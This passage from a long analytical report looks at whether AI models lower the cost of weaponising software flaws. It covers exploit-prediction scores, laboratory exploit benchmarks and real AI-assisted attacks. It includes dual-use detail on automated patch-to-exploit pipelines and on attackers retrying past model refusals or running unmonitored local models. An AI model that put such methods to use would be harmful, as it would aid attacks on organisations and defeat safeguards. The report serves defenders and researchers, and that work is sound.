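Attackers didn't depend on public code, though. The percentages in the table imply that at most about 470 of the 921 exploited flaws had a public exploit of either kind. For the rest, attackers must have written an exploit, bought one or found one that the researchers' sources missed. The lack of public code did discourage attackers, who exploited only about 2% of the flaws that had none, compared with 16.5% of those with a published proof of concept.

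If AI could write a proof of concept for every flaw, exploitation would almost certainly rise by less than the eightfold gap between 2% and 16.5% suggests. Researchers prefer to write exploits for important software, which attackers would have targeted anyway, and toolkit makers may add an exploit because attackers are already using the flaw. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security, 2021) concluded that early publication of exploit code does shift the timeline in attackers' favor, so some of the effect is probably real, though the table can't show how much.

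Such percentages can mislead, as another result from 2019 shows. Attackers exploited 11.7% of flaws that involve memory corruption, three times the overall rate. But when the model accounts for the maker, the exploit code and the other variables, memory corruption slightly lowers the predicted chance of attack. Attackers probably exploited these flaws more often because of other factors that tended to accompany memory corruption.

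### Most exploited flaws reach very few organisations

Attackers use some flaws far more widely than others. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, a study with FIRST of 237,687 published flaws (CVEs), found that half of the exploited ones never appeared in more than 0.02% of organisations, or two in 10,000. Under 5% of exploited flaws reached more than one organisation in ten. Since attackers had exploited about 6% of all CVEs, fewer than three in a thousand became that widespread.

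Some of this depends on which software people use. In the 2019 study, Jacobs and colleagues found that only 44% of the CVEs they examined ever showed up as open flaws in the corporate networks they had data on. They say this is because companies don't use all the software in the catalogue and nobody has written scanner checks for some of the flaws. AI can make a flaw in an obscure program easier to exploit, but the program will still have few users to attack.

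Attackers also keep using old exploits that still work. Cyentia found that 38% of exploitation attempts targeted flaws more than ten years old. If an old exploit still gets an attacker into enough machines, the attacker gains little from an easier way to build new ones. Attackers can also stop exploiting a flaw and later resume. In December 2022, only 53% of the flaws then on CISA's KEV list showed any activity in the EPSS data.

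However, the EPSS sensors, like VulnCheck's honeypots, can easily miss attacks on a few chosen victims. *Day 9｜EPSS* (蔡小靚, 2026) gives the example of a flaw in Juniper network equipment. The flaw is on CISA's KEV list, so somebody has used it, but its EPSS score was only 1.7%. An attacker needs local access to exploit it, and it has appeared only in a small number of targeted attacks. Four flaws that attackers had used on a mass scale all scored above 99%. A low score therefore means that widespread attempts are unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a targeted attack by a capable group.

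Jacobs and colleagues note that the sensors mostly sit at the edge of ordinary computer networks, so they are also less suited to detecting attacks on industrial equipment, vehicles or medical devices. For certain common types of web flaw, defenders rarely write a separate signature for each flaw, because one general signature catches them all. Cross-site request forgery, the type Otto found in WPIDE, is one of these. If attackers used his flaw on thousands of websites, the sensors might well raise an alarm without linking it to his CVE number, and EPSS would gain no data from the attacks.

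### Estimating past exploitation with LEV

In 2025 Peter Mell of the US standards agency NIST and Jonathan Spring of CISA proposed a second estimate, called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV). It gives the probability that attackers have exploited a flaw since its publication. One purpose is to estimate how many exploited flaws are missing from KEV lists.

LEV combines a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the chance that it has been attacked at least once. If the scores at the start of successive 30-day periods were p₁, p₂, … pₙ, LEV is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ). A flaw that scores only 2% in each of twelve periods has an LEV of 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. Mell and Spring treat the result as a lower bound.

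Any error in EPSS carries over into LEV and grows with each period, so LEV isn't independent evidence. The switch from EPSS version 4 to version 5 on 15 June 2026 showed how large the effect can be. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*, a page that tracks one flaw's score, records a rise in probability that day from 0.04% to 0.71%. If each score held for a year, the old one would give a LEV of 0.5% and the new one 8%. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613* records a similar jump for another flaw on the same day, from 0.09% to 0.69%. The most likely cause of both jumps is the new model, since Empirical Security had changed how it converts the model's output into probabilities.

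### Which attacks can run without a person

EPSS shows which flaws attackers have tended to use. Another scheme, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), replaces a numerical score with a few questions used to decide how fast to patch. One question is whether the flaw is "automatable", which directly affects how much effort it takes to use. A flaw is automatable if an attacker can reliably automate the first four phases of the kill chain, from reconnaissance to exploitation. It isn't automatable if, for example, attackers can't search for vulnerable machines over the network, or if a person has to adapt the exploit to each target.

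The answer now helps to set legally binding patching deadlines for US federal agencies under CISA's June directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026). *SSVC just got teeth. Half the decision was never in the CVE* (Verma and Hindman, 2026) explains that an agency has three days to patch if the system is exposed to the internet and the flaw is on the KEV list, is automatable and can give an attacker total control. Otherwise, the agency may have 14 days, 60 days or until the next upgrade.

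CISA's data are still too incomplete to give the share of automatable flaws in the whole catalogue. Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found that CISA had published SSVC judgements for only 45.8% of CVEs. VulnCheck generates its own for about 90%, and Verma and Hindman say that such feeds can use components of the CVSS score, such as whether the attack works over a network, to judge whether a flaw is automatable.

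That shortcut assumes that automation depends only on the flaw. If an AI agent can adapt an exploit to each target without help, a flaw that was not automatable in 2024 may have become so, even though nothing in its CVSS score has changed. A rise in the share of mass attacks that use flaws marked "no" for automation would suggest this is happening. Separately, Verma and Hindman object that the directive treats each flaw alone, while attackers combine them.

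### What cheaper weaponisation would look like

EPSS was trained on attacks by people who had to spend time or money on their exploits. If AI greatly reduces the time and money needed, the model will keep giving low scores to flaws that used to be too much trouble to exploit, until its training data includes enough attacks on them. Ramy Houssaini of the internet company Cloudflare told CSO Online that EPSS is already outdated because it relies on 30 days of old data, whereas AI has cut the time to exploitation to minutes. The 30 days is actually how far ahead the model predicts, and version 3 was trained on a year of data. But his objection holds for flaws that are attacked before anyone has written about them or published code. Most of the newly exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data, though, were attacked more than a month after they were published.

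EPSS also covers only flaws with a published CVE entry, so it can't show an increase in secret zero-days. Some public flaws are missing from it too. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 CVE numbers that were already in public use but had no record in the official list.

In laboratory tests, *FORGE* (2026) found that a system of several AI agents exploited published flaws with low EPSS scores about as often as those with high scores, at a cost of about $1.50 per flaw. Technical difficulty may never have been the main reason attackers ignored low-scoring flaws, or these flaws may be harder for people but not for AI. Researchers would need to test human experts on the same flaws to distinguish these explanations. Either way, a low score is not evidence that an AI system would fail to exploit the flaw.

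If attackers had such systems and wanted to use them widely, attacks on low-scoring flaws should become more common than the scores predict. Suppose 30,000 flaws have an average score of 0.5%. If the scores are accurate, attackers would try to exploit about 150 of them in the next 30 days. If they tried 600, attacks would have become easier or attackers' aims would have changed. Public exploit code should also become a weaker predictor of attacks, because attackers would no longer need it and AI would let researchers publish it for flaws that nobody wants to attack.

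The checks made in 2026 are indirect, but most suggest continuity. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes a report by FIRST in which total disclosures rose sharply while the number of flaws on CISA's KEV list or with EPSS scores above 10% stayed largely flat. The EPSS result is partly circular, since a model trained on past attacks will give few high scores to flaws that don't resemble past targets. The KEV count doesn't have this problem, and Cisco Talos also found that it grew slowly, rising 13% on the year before while all CVEs rose 49%.

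*Hay and Needles*, an autumn 2026 post by Empirical Security, reports that disclosures had more than tripled during the year, that the number of exploited flaws had not grown as fast, and that exploited flaws were easier to spot than the number of disclosures suggests. If attackers had begun to exploit flaws regardless of the signs that used to predict exploitation, the exploited ones should have become harder to spot. Empirical Security sells such predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it also has the data to notice a change.

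The jump in scores on 15 June weakly suggests the opposite. If version 5's scores are accurate for the two flaws that cvelogic tracked, version 4 had understated their chance of attack by a factor of about eight for one and 18 for the other. Easier weaponisation would produce underestimates like these across many low-scoring flaws, but so would poor calibration of version 4 for such flaws from the start, and two examples are too few to tell which explanation is right. A proper test would keep one version of the model and one set of sensors fixed, then compare predicted with actual attacks among low-scoring flaws month by month. It would also have to allow for attackers who choose low-scoring flaws because defenders leave them unpatched. Jacobs and colleagues raised that possibility in 2023 but had no evidence of it.

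Even a clean result from this test could miss a large effect. Attackers with free exploits might still prefer popular products reachable from the internet, because that is where the victims are. AI would then make attacks faster and more frequent on the flaws that EPSS already rates highly. Google's 2026 figures would fit this, since most of the increase it found was in n-days. EPSS could still rank flaws correctly, because it predicts whether anyone will attack a flaw, not how many attacks there will be or how many will succeed.

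## Can AI turn a flaw into an attack that works reliably?

In 2026, the best AI models wrote working exploits for many recently fixed flaws within hours, work that had often taken specialists weeks. In one test, each exploit cost about $2,000. But the models succeeded on machines that testers had prepared for them, and an exploit that works there may fail on a real target's computer.

### From a crash to a dependable exploit

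The lowest level of success is a proof of concept, which for many flaws just means making the program crash. Writing one requires finding the mistake and working out what input reaches it, but a crash alone gives the attacker no data or control.

A test exploit gives the attacker control, such as the ability to run commands, on a machine set up for testing. This is harder than crashing the program because the program has to keep running and do what the attacker wants. Browsers and operating systems also have protections meant to contain a program that has gone wrong, so the attacker may need more than one flaw.

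A dependable exploit also works on machines the attacker has never seen. Many systems randomize where programs keep their data in memory, so an exploit that relies on one arrangement may succeed once and crash the program the next time. A crash can alert the defenders. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that an attacker may get only one attempt, which is why stability matters so much in exploits that people buy and sell.

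The gap between these levels depends on the flaw. If a program fails to check a password in some situation, that failure will usually occur on every machine with the same version and settings, so a test exploit is already close to dependable. Memory-handling flaws are less predictable. Most of the laboratory tests below use memory flaws in browsers and operating systems, whereas most of the known AI-assisted attacks hit web software and servers. The tests may therefore make ordinary websites look harder for AI to attack than they are, even if they overstate how easily it can attack a well-protected laptop.

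### The jump in April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind Project Glasswing, was the first to do well at the middle level. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compared it with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got partway on 29 more. These are counts of attempts, and the number of different flaws involved is smaller.

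Anthropic also ran its models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1 to 5. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest grades, at least twice as many as Opus 4.6. It took complete control of the program's execution in ten cases, while Opus 4.6 reached grade 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 much more at exploiting flaws than at finding crashes, but it still caused about 60 minor crashes for every case of complete control.

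Mythos Preview could not build a working exploit for every flaw it found. It failed with one in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, and Anthropic thinks another, a 16-year-old mistake in the video software FFmpeg, would be hard to turn into a functioning exploit. But when Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight, they had a complete exploit by morning.

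Outsiders at first disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was much of an advance. Epoch AI attributes the disagreement partly to some people having tested an earlier version, and partly to benchmarks on which several models already scored near the maximum. Newer, harder tests showed a clear gap, and Epoch AI concludes that the model was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws.

### Exploit-writing tests with known flaws

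Cheng and colleagues describe two of the harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built ExploitBench from 41 fixed flaws in V8, the component that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix for one flaw. The benchmark checks for 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker likes. To test the more advanced ones, it repeats the exploit with data arranged differently in memory, so an exploit that works by luck fails. This makes ExploitBench one of the few tests that measure any part of an exploit's reliability.

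Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so in the standard setup, though one succeeded on two flaws with proprietary tooling. For one flaw from 2023, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had once discussed the same approach and dismissed it as too complex.

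ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. The model receives a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it, so the test isolates the step from crash to exploit. With two hours per task and some of the usual protections switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Mythos Preview broke into another 69 targets by some other route. It still failed on about three-quarters of the tasks, even though the conditions favoured the attacker.

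Neither benchmark measures how quickly an attacker can turn a new fix into an exploit, which is what matters for n-days. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026), using 18 security fixes for Firefox and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker can compare software before and after a fix to see what changed, and the researchers gave each model the material needed for this comparison. The models had no internet access and three attempts at each flaw. An exploit counted only if it worked on the vulnerable version and, for Firefox, failed on the fixed one.

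Mythos Preview triggered its first Firefox flaw in about 12 minutes, had its first working exploit in just under an hour, and finished eight exploits in about 12 hours. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, publishes fixes in its source code before it releases them to users, and the median gap for these flaws was 19 days. An attacker could therefore have had an exploit more than two weeks before most of the fixes reached users.

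Windows was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. Mythos Preview still crashed the system using 18 of the 21 flaws, for about $2,200 in total. For $15,700, it also built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user account full control.

| Test | Flaws | Working exploits by Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox fixes | 18 | 8 (44%) | 2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Windows kernel fixes | 21 | 8 (38%) | 0 (Opus 4.8) |
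| ExploitBench | 41 | 21 (51%) | 0 (other models, standard setup) |
| ExploitGym | 898 | 157 (17%) | 15 (Opus 4.6) |

Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that one person could get exploits for a good fraction of a month's patches within a day or so. Their own conclusion goes somewhat further: that one person without special expertise can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon. But Mythos Preview failed on 13 of the 21 Windows flaws, and its eight Firefox exploits took longer than an afternoon. The researchers had also prepared the test machines, the analysis tools and a way to check each result, which takes some expertise.

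Each set of exploits is only part of an attack. The Windows exploits require the attacker to already have an account on the machine, and each had to work on only one exact version of Windows. The Firefox exploits ran against one component of the browser on its own, without the browser's other defences.

The Windows test raises doubts about existing forecasts of which flaws will be exploited. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. That doesn't contradict Microsoft's ratings, because a crash isn't an exploit. But it also built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Xiao and colleagues argue that Microsoft based its ratings on what human researchers can do and may have to change them.

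Tests probably resemble real targets most closely for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money automatically. Their code is usually public, and a local copy behaves much like the original. Cheng and colleagues gave Anthropic's models 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation, for a total of $35 million at prices on the days of the real thefts. Because the researchers chose only contracts that had already been exploited, the perfect score doesn't mean that most contracts are vulnerable.

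### Newer models

Since April, models have improved at finding flaws and at exploiting them, but the two skills have not always improved together. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, released in June, was far better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. In July, it reported that Claude Opus 5 had improved at finding flaws but was still substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. The number of flaws a model finds is therefore a poor guide to how many it could use in attacks.

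Anthropic says in its document on Mythos 5.1 that the model equals or exceeds Mythos 5 on its internal security tests and substantially outperforms Opus 5 on nearly all of them, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, is better at discovering flaws. As Opus 5 showed, this doesn't establish how much better it is at exploiting them.

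*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where the best model in May had achieved full code execution on about half the flaws. Memorization may explain some of this result, because the flaws are old enough for information about them to be in the training data. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra achieved code execution much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less computation. During these tests, it also found two previously unknown flaws in V8 and used them in an exploit.

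OpenAI also had experts test Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both. It combined the browser flaws into an attack that, when the browser opened a web page file, ran commands on the computer outside the browser's protections. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control. These results go well beyond those of the Firefox and Windows tests, because Astra had no fix to work from and had to defeat several layers of defence.

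A few successes don't show how often the model would succeed, and it often failed in an outside evaluation. The security-testing firm Irregular gives models a concrete goal and real software and hardware to attack, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited multiple zero-days and did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges. But it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none of the "Elite" ones.

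Costs have varied as much as success rates. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits* describes an older experiment in which AI systems produced more than 40 working exploits with various protections in place. A standard attempt cost about $30 and the hardest success about $50, compared with about $2,000 for each of Mythos Preview's Windows exploits. The cost of turning a flaw into a working exploit therefore depends heavily on the target, so an average would be of little use.

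### Whether attackers have the same models

Developers usually run these tests with the safeguards off, or with special access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. OpenAI also limits access to Astra's most advanced security abilities. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

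This makes the best models less useful to criminals, but a refusal rate of 91.5% still lets through about one request in 12, and an attacker can try again. OpenAI has other defences, including software that watches for misuse across conversations. Attackers can also run weaker models on their own computers, where no company can refuse or monitor their requests. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would become widely available within six to 12 months. If they were right, the restrictions mainly give defenders more time.

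### AI-written exploits in real attacks

The AI-developed zero-day from May shows that an exploit can work without being dangerous. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), it let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication, the second check that many services require after a password, but only if the attacker already had a valid username and password for each target. The flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, a kind that conventional scanning tools tend to miss and AI models are good at spotting.

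GTIG says only that its discovery of the exploit before the planned mass attack "may have prevented its use". So the case is good evidence that criminals can get AI to help find and exploit an unknown flaw, but it doesn't show that the exploit would have worked across many real systems. According to SiliconANGLE, GTIG's chief analyst, John Hultquist, thinks there are probably many more AI-developed zero-days that nobody has traced, which is plausible but hard to test.

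Some attackers seem to be using AI to make their exploits more reliable. GTIG saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check proof-of-concept exploits. Others used AI agents alongside deliberately vulnerable practice systems, which GTIG takes as a sign that they want to improve reliability before using their exploits.

The PaperCut attacks are stronger evidence that AI-written exploits can work on real targets. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two zero-day flaws in PaperCut's software for managing office printers. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that security researchers, including the firm Huntress, used AI to produce working exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Four days after disclosure, attackers began a campaign, tracked by the monitoring firm GreyNoise,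 that hit hundreds of organisations. They are thought to have built their exploits with AI. In one victim's network, they gained control of the central administrator's account within minutes.

An exploit that gets into hundreds of organisations is reliable. AI's contribution is less certain. Other attackers already had working exploits, and the researchers' experience shows only that AI could have produced new ones in time. Still, a gap of one to four days leaves little time for human specialists and fits the laboratory results well.

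In October, AI-assisted attackers breached a more sensitive target. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that a suspected China-linked group used an AI-assisted exploit chain to take full control of 25 servers, then targeted the system that manages accounts in a US government environment.

CVE-2026-1731 is a flaw that AI found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Attackers exploited it within four days, but the AI that found it may not have helped them write the exploit.

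The clearest case of automated weaponisation is exploit_agent, an AI framework. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that attackers had used it to turn security patches into exploits without human involvement, the first such case it had seen. Riley explains that the framework watched for patches to popular web applications, drafted exploits for the flaws they revealed, and ran those exploits automatically. It used several models, some from leading developers and some running on local machines. Two months earlier, GTIG had said it had not seen any fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets.

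GTIG found exploit_agent and stolen data on a server that its operator had left exposed. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server also held tools for guessing passwords, so some of the thefts may not have involved AI-written exploits. The case shows that someone automated the whole process from patch to attempted attack, but not how many of the attempts succeeded.

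### Why n-days may suit attackers better

GTIG argues that attackers may gain more from using AI on n-days than from using it to look for zero-days. According to Riley's summary, this is because an attacker working from a patched flaw has a finite amount of material to study. A patch changes a limited amount of code, and somewhere in the change is a mistake that the software's maker thought worth fixing. Someone hunting for a zero-day has to search a whole program that may contain no usable flaw, and cannot know when to stop.

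Anthropic's costs illustrate the difference between searching for unknown flaws and working from patches. The run in which Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $50, but Anthropic could not have known in advance which run would succeed. It paid just under $20,000 for about a thousand runs, which also produced several dozen other findings. The OpenBSD flaw only let an attacker crash machines. Working from Windows patches, Mythos Preview triggered 18 flaws for about $120 each, and an attacker would know before starting that every one was real.

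The argument is about efficiency, but some attackers have reasons to choose a less efficient attack. An n-day loses value as people install the fix, and the best-defended organisations may install it first. N-days should therefore suit a criminal who will attack any of a thousand companies better than a spy who wants to get into one particular ministry and can't switch to an easier victim. Google's finding that most of the 2026 growth in exploited flaws came from n-days fits this pattern, although it doesn't show that AI was the cause.

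Work on known flaws can also turn up unknown ones. Astra found its two unknown V8 flaws during a test about known ones. If models often find zero-days while exploiting n-days, the extra cost of a zero-day will fall even for attackers who aren't looking for one.

### Exploit code that doesn't work

Much of the public exploit code written by AI seems to be of little use. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 CVEs from 2025, a 16.5% increase in its measure of coverage. It links much of the growth to AI-generated proofs of concept, including some that don't work or are misleading. Jacob Baines, VulnCheck's chief technology officer, calls much of this "AI-generated slop" and says it makes real risks harder to distinguish.

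VulnCheck's finding and the laboratory results can both be right. Most of the code VulnCheck describes dates from 2025, before Mythos Preview. In a laboratory, an automatic check rejects every exploit that fails, but anyone can publish an exploit without running it. The finding also concerns only the growth in public exploits. Even if the entire 16.5% increase were worthless, it would make up about a seventh of the total.

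Bad exploit code is mainly a problem for people who rely on what others publish. An unskilled attacker may waste days on exploits that never work, and a defender may rush to patch a flaw because someone has published a useless exploit for it. An attacker with a capable model and a copy of the target software can test each exploit and discard the ones that fail, like the laboratory graders do. Capable criminals also depend less on public code. VulnCheck found that roughly a third of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files for payment, still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

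### What time-to-exploit averages measure

People often cite falling "time-to-exploit" as evidence that AI has sped up attacks. This is usually the average number of days from the release of a fix to the first known attack. A zero-day counts as a negative number because the attack comes before the fix. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites an average of −7 days from the 2026 annual report of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and takes it to mean that attackers often exploit flaws a week before a patch exists.

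We can't infer the typical case from an average of −7 days, because a few long-hidden zero-days can make the average negative by themselves. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its fix and three others 5, 10 and 17 days after theirs. The average is −7 days, although three of the four attacks came after the fix.

The average is also a poor measure of AI's effect on n-day attacks. However fast a model turns a fix into an exploit, the time-to-exploit for that flaw can't drop below zero, so only zero-days can make the average negative. Faster n-day attacks can even raise the average. If AI let attackers exploit ten more flaws one day after their fixes, the average in the example would go from −7 days to about −1. Attackers would appear to have slowed down, even though defenders would be in more danger.

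Comparisons over time can mislead too. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. Comparing that with Mandiant's −7 would exaggerate the change, because the older figure leaves out zero-days. VulnCheck's figure of 80 days for the first half of 2026 doesn't contradict the −7, because it is a median, covers a different set of flaws, and counts from the CVE's publication. These averages also leave out flaws that nobody has attacked, so they can't show whether a newly patched flaw has become more likely to be attacked.

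A more useful statistic would be the share of all newly fixed flaws that attackers exploit within, say, a week of the fix, with zero-days counted separately. The closest available figure is VulnCheck's count of flaws attacked within a month of publication, which stayed at about 200 through June 2026. AI's speed in the laboratory had not produced a visible surge in such attacks by then, though the count ended before the PaperCut attacks and the discovery of exploit_agent.

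### How far the limit has fallen

Weaponising n-days is no longer much of an obstacle for an attacker who can use one of the best models, at least for web applications and similar server software. The laboratory tests and the PaperCut and exploit_agent cases all support this. Weaponisation is still an obstacle for browsers and operating systems. Mythos Preview failed on more than half of the Firefox and Windows fixes, and its successes covered only part of an attack. GPT-6 Astra would probably do better, but its safeguards make it harder for attackers to use.

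AI probably enables new attackers who have little skill, while mainly making skilled attackers faster. Suppose an amateur used to have a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning a given Windows kernel fix into a working exploit. Mythos Preview's 38% success rate would multiply that chance by 380. A government team that could already exploit 80% of such fixes would not succeed much more often, but it could save weeks on each exploit and attempt many more of them.

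AI has clearly made zero-days easier to exploit in the laboratory, but the evidence that it has done so in real attacks is much weaker. Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened software, which would have been among the most expensive work in the field a year earlier, but it failed most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges. The one well-documented criminal zero-day exploit built with AI required stolen passwords and may never have worked at scale. If a criminal group were found using an AI-built exploit chain against an up-to-date phone or browser, that would be a strong sign that attackers had caught up with the laboratories.

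## How do attackers get in, and how long do flaws stay open?

In about a third of the intrusions investigators traced in 2025, attackers got in through a software flaw. In the rest, they logged in with stolen passwords, deceived employees, came through suppliers or used access someone else had gained. AI's ability to write exploits therefore matters directly for only some attacks, and even then the attacker needs a reachable, unpatched system.

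### Where intrusions begin

The best-known figures come from two annual reports. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) combines data from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers. It covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers only attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025.

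| How attackers got in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen password | 13% | 9% |
| Deception | 16% phishing, 6% pretexting | 11% voice phishing, 6% email phishing |
| Supplier | 48% (overlaps with the other rows) | 5% |

Phishing means tricking someone into giving up a password or letting an attacker in. Pretexting is a slower version in which the attacker first wins the person's trust with an invented story, often by phone.

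The two reports disagree most about suppliers because they define the category differently. Verizon counts any breach involving a third party, and links the rise in such breaches to companies' reliance on outside services and software. In its data, a break-in through a supplier's faulty product can therefore probably count as both a supplier breach and an exploited flaw. Mandiant counts a breach as a supplier breach only if the attacker broke into one organisation and used that access to get into another.

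Definitions also affect the figures for passwords. Mandiant counts a case as voice phishing if a caller talks an employee into revealing a password, and mostly reserves "stolen credentials" for cases where the first sign of trouble is an attacker logging in with a valid password. Both reports' figures cover only how attackers first got in. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) notes that stolen passwords appear at some stage in 36% of Verizon's cases, nearly three times the share that began with one.

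The close match between Mandiant's and Verizon's figures for exploited flaws is partly luck. In 10% of Mandiant's cases, the attackers took over a foothold that another group had established, and some of those earlier groups must have used a flaw. If they used the same mix of methods as the attackers in the other cases, flaws account for about 36% of Mandiant's cases. Verizon also excludes employees' mistakes and misuse of their access, while Mandiant's total includes insiders, who account for 6% of cases.

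Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of the break-ins in Verizon's data, up from 20% a year earlier, according to TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. That made exploits the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. The change may be less sudden than it looks, because exploits have led Mandiant's list for six years running, and Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) attributes part of the fall in the share of break-ins using stolen passwords to a change in Verizon's method. Both datasets end before Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so they describe attacks before AI became good at writing exploits.

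### Ways in that don't depend on flaws

If AI doubled the number of breaches through software flaws and changed nothing else, total breaches would rise by 31%, based on Verizon's figures. A tenfold increase in breaches through flaws would nearly quadruple the total. Defenders have less to gain from the same technology. Fixing every flaw in time would prevent at most 31% of breaches, and fewer in practice because some attackers would switch to another way in.

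Verizon traces 38% of breaches at manufacturers to exploited flaws, but only 22% at financial firms and 20% in healthcare. Better flaw-finding should therefore change the risk to manufacturers more than the risk to healthcare providers.

AI can also help attackers deceive people, which requires no software flaw. Mandiant says that attackers use language models to replace mass emails with personal messages that build trust. Voice phishing was the second most common way in, according to Mandiant. It is harder to block automatically than email because a live person steers the conversation. Verizon found that in simulated attacks on employees, calls and text messages succeeded 40% more often than emails. Because each call needs a live caller, a group can only try to deceive so many people. An AI system that could hold a convincing conversation would remove that limit. This had probably not happened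 on a large scale in 2025, since Mandiant does not consider it a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

Verizon's data also suggest that attackers' use of AI mostly saved them work. The median attacker researched or used AI help with 15 known techniques. But when attackers used AI to develop malicious software, dozens of existing programs usually did the same thing. Less than 2.5% of the cases involved rare techniques.

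### Which flaws attackers can reach

Outsiders need a system they can reach over the internet. That is probably why website software made up a third of the newly exploited flaws in VulnCheck's count for the first half of 2026. Garrity also found that attackers had begun exploiting new flaws in products from most makers of network edge devices, such as firewalls and routers. These devices connect a company's network to the internet, so their owners can't simply hide them from outsiders.

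The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers use most often in 2025 were all in business software on internet-facing servers: SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint. Attackers could exploit all three without an account, and did so before fixes existed. At least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before SAP released a patch, and six more began exploiting it afterwards. At least two groups exploited the SharePoint flaw before the fix, and three more did so afterwards. AI that turns patches into exploits would help these later groups most.

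AI can find flaws in whatever is exposed, but it can't make an unreachable system reachable. Companies are also exposing more by installing AI products, which often have access to confidential information. Garrity identified 28 known exploited vulnerabilities in such products, and attackers had tried ten of them against VulnCheck's honeypots.

Defenders can reduce exposure without a patch by disconnecting the system. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that governments and companies around the world took websites offline on 21 October 2026 because of two critical flaws in PHP. Disconnecting protects against a flaw immediately, but few organisations can keep their websites offline for long.

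### Buying a way in

An attacker who can't get into a network can pay someone who already has. Access brokers are criminals who break into many networks and pass the access on to others, who then steal data or demand a ransom. In 2025, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), 30% of the ransomware attacks that Mandiant investigated began with access gained by another group. That was double the share in 2024 and made it the most common way these attacks began.

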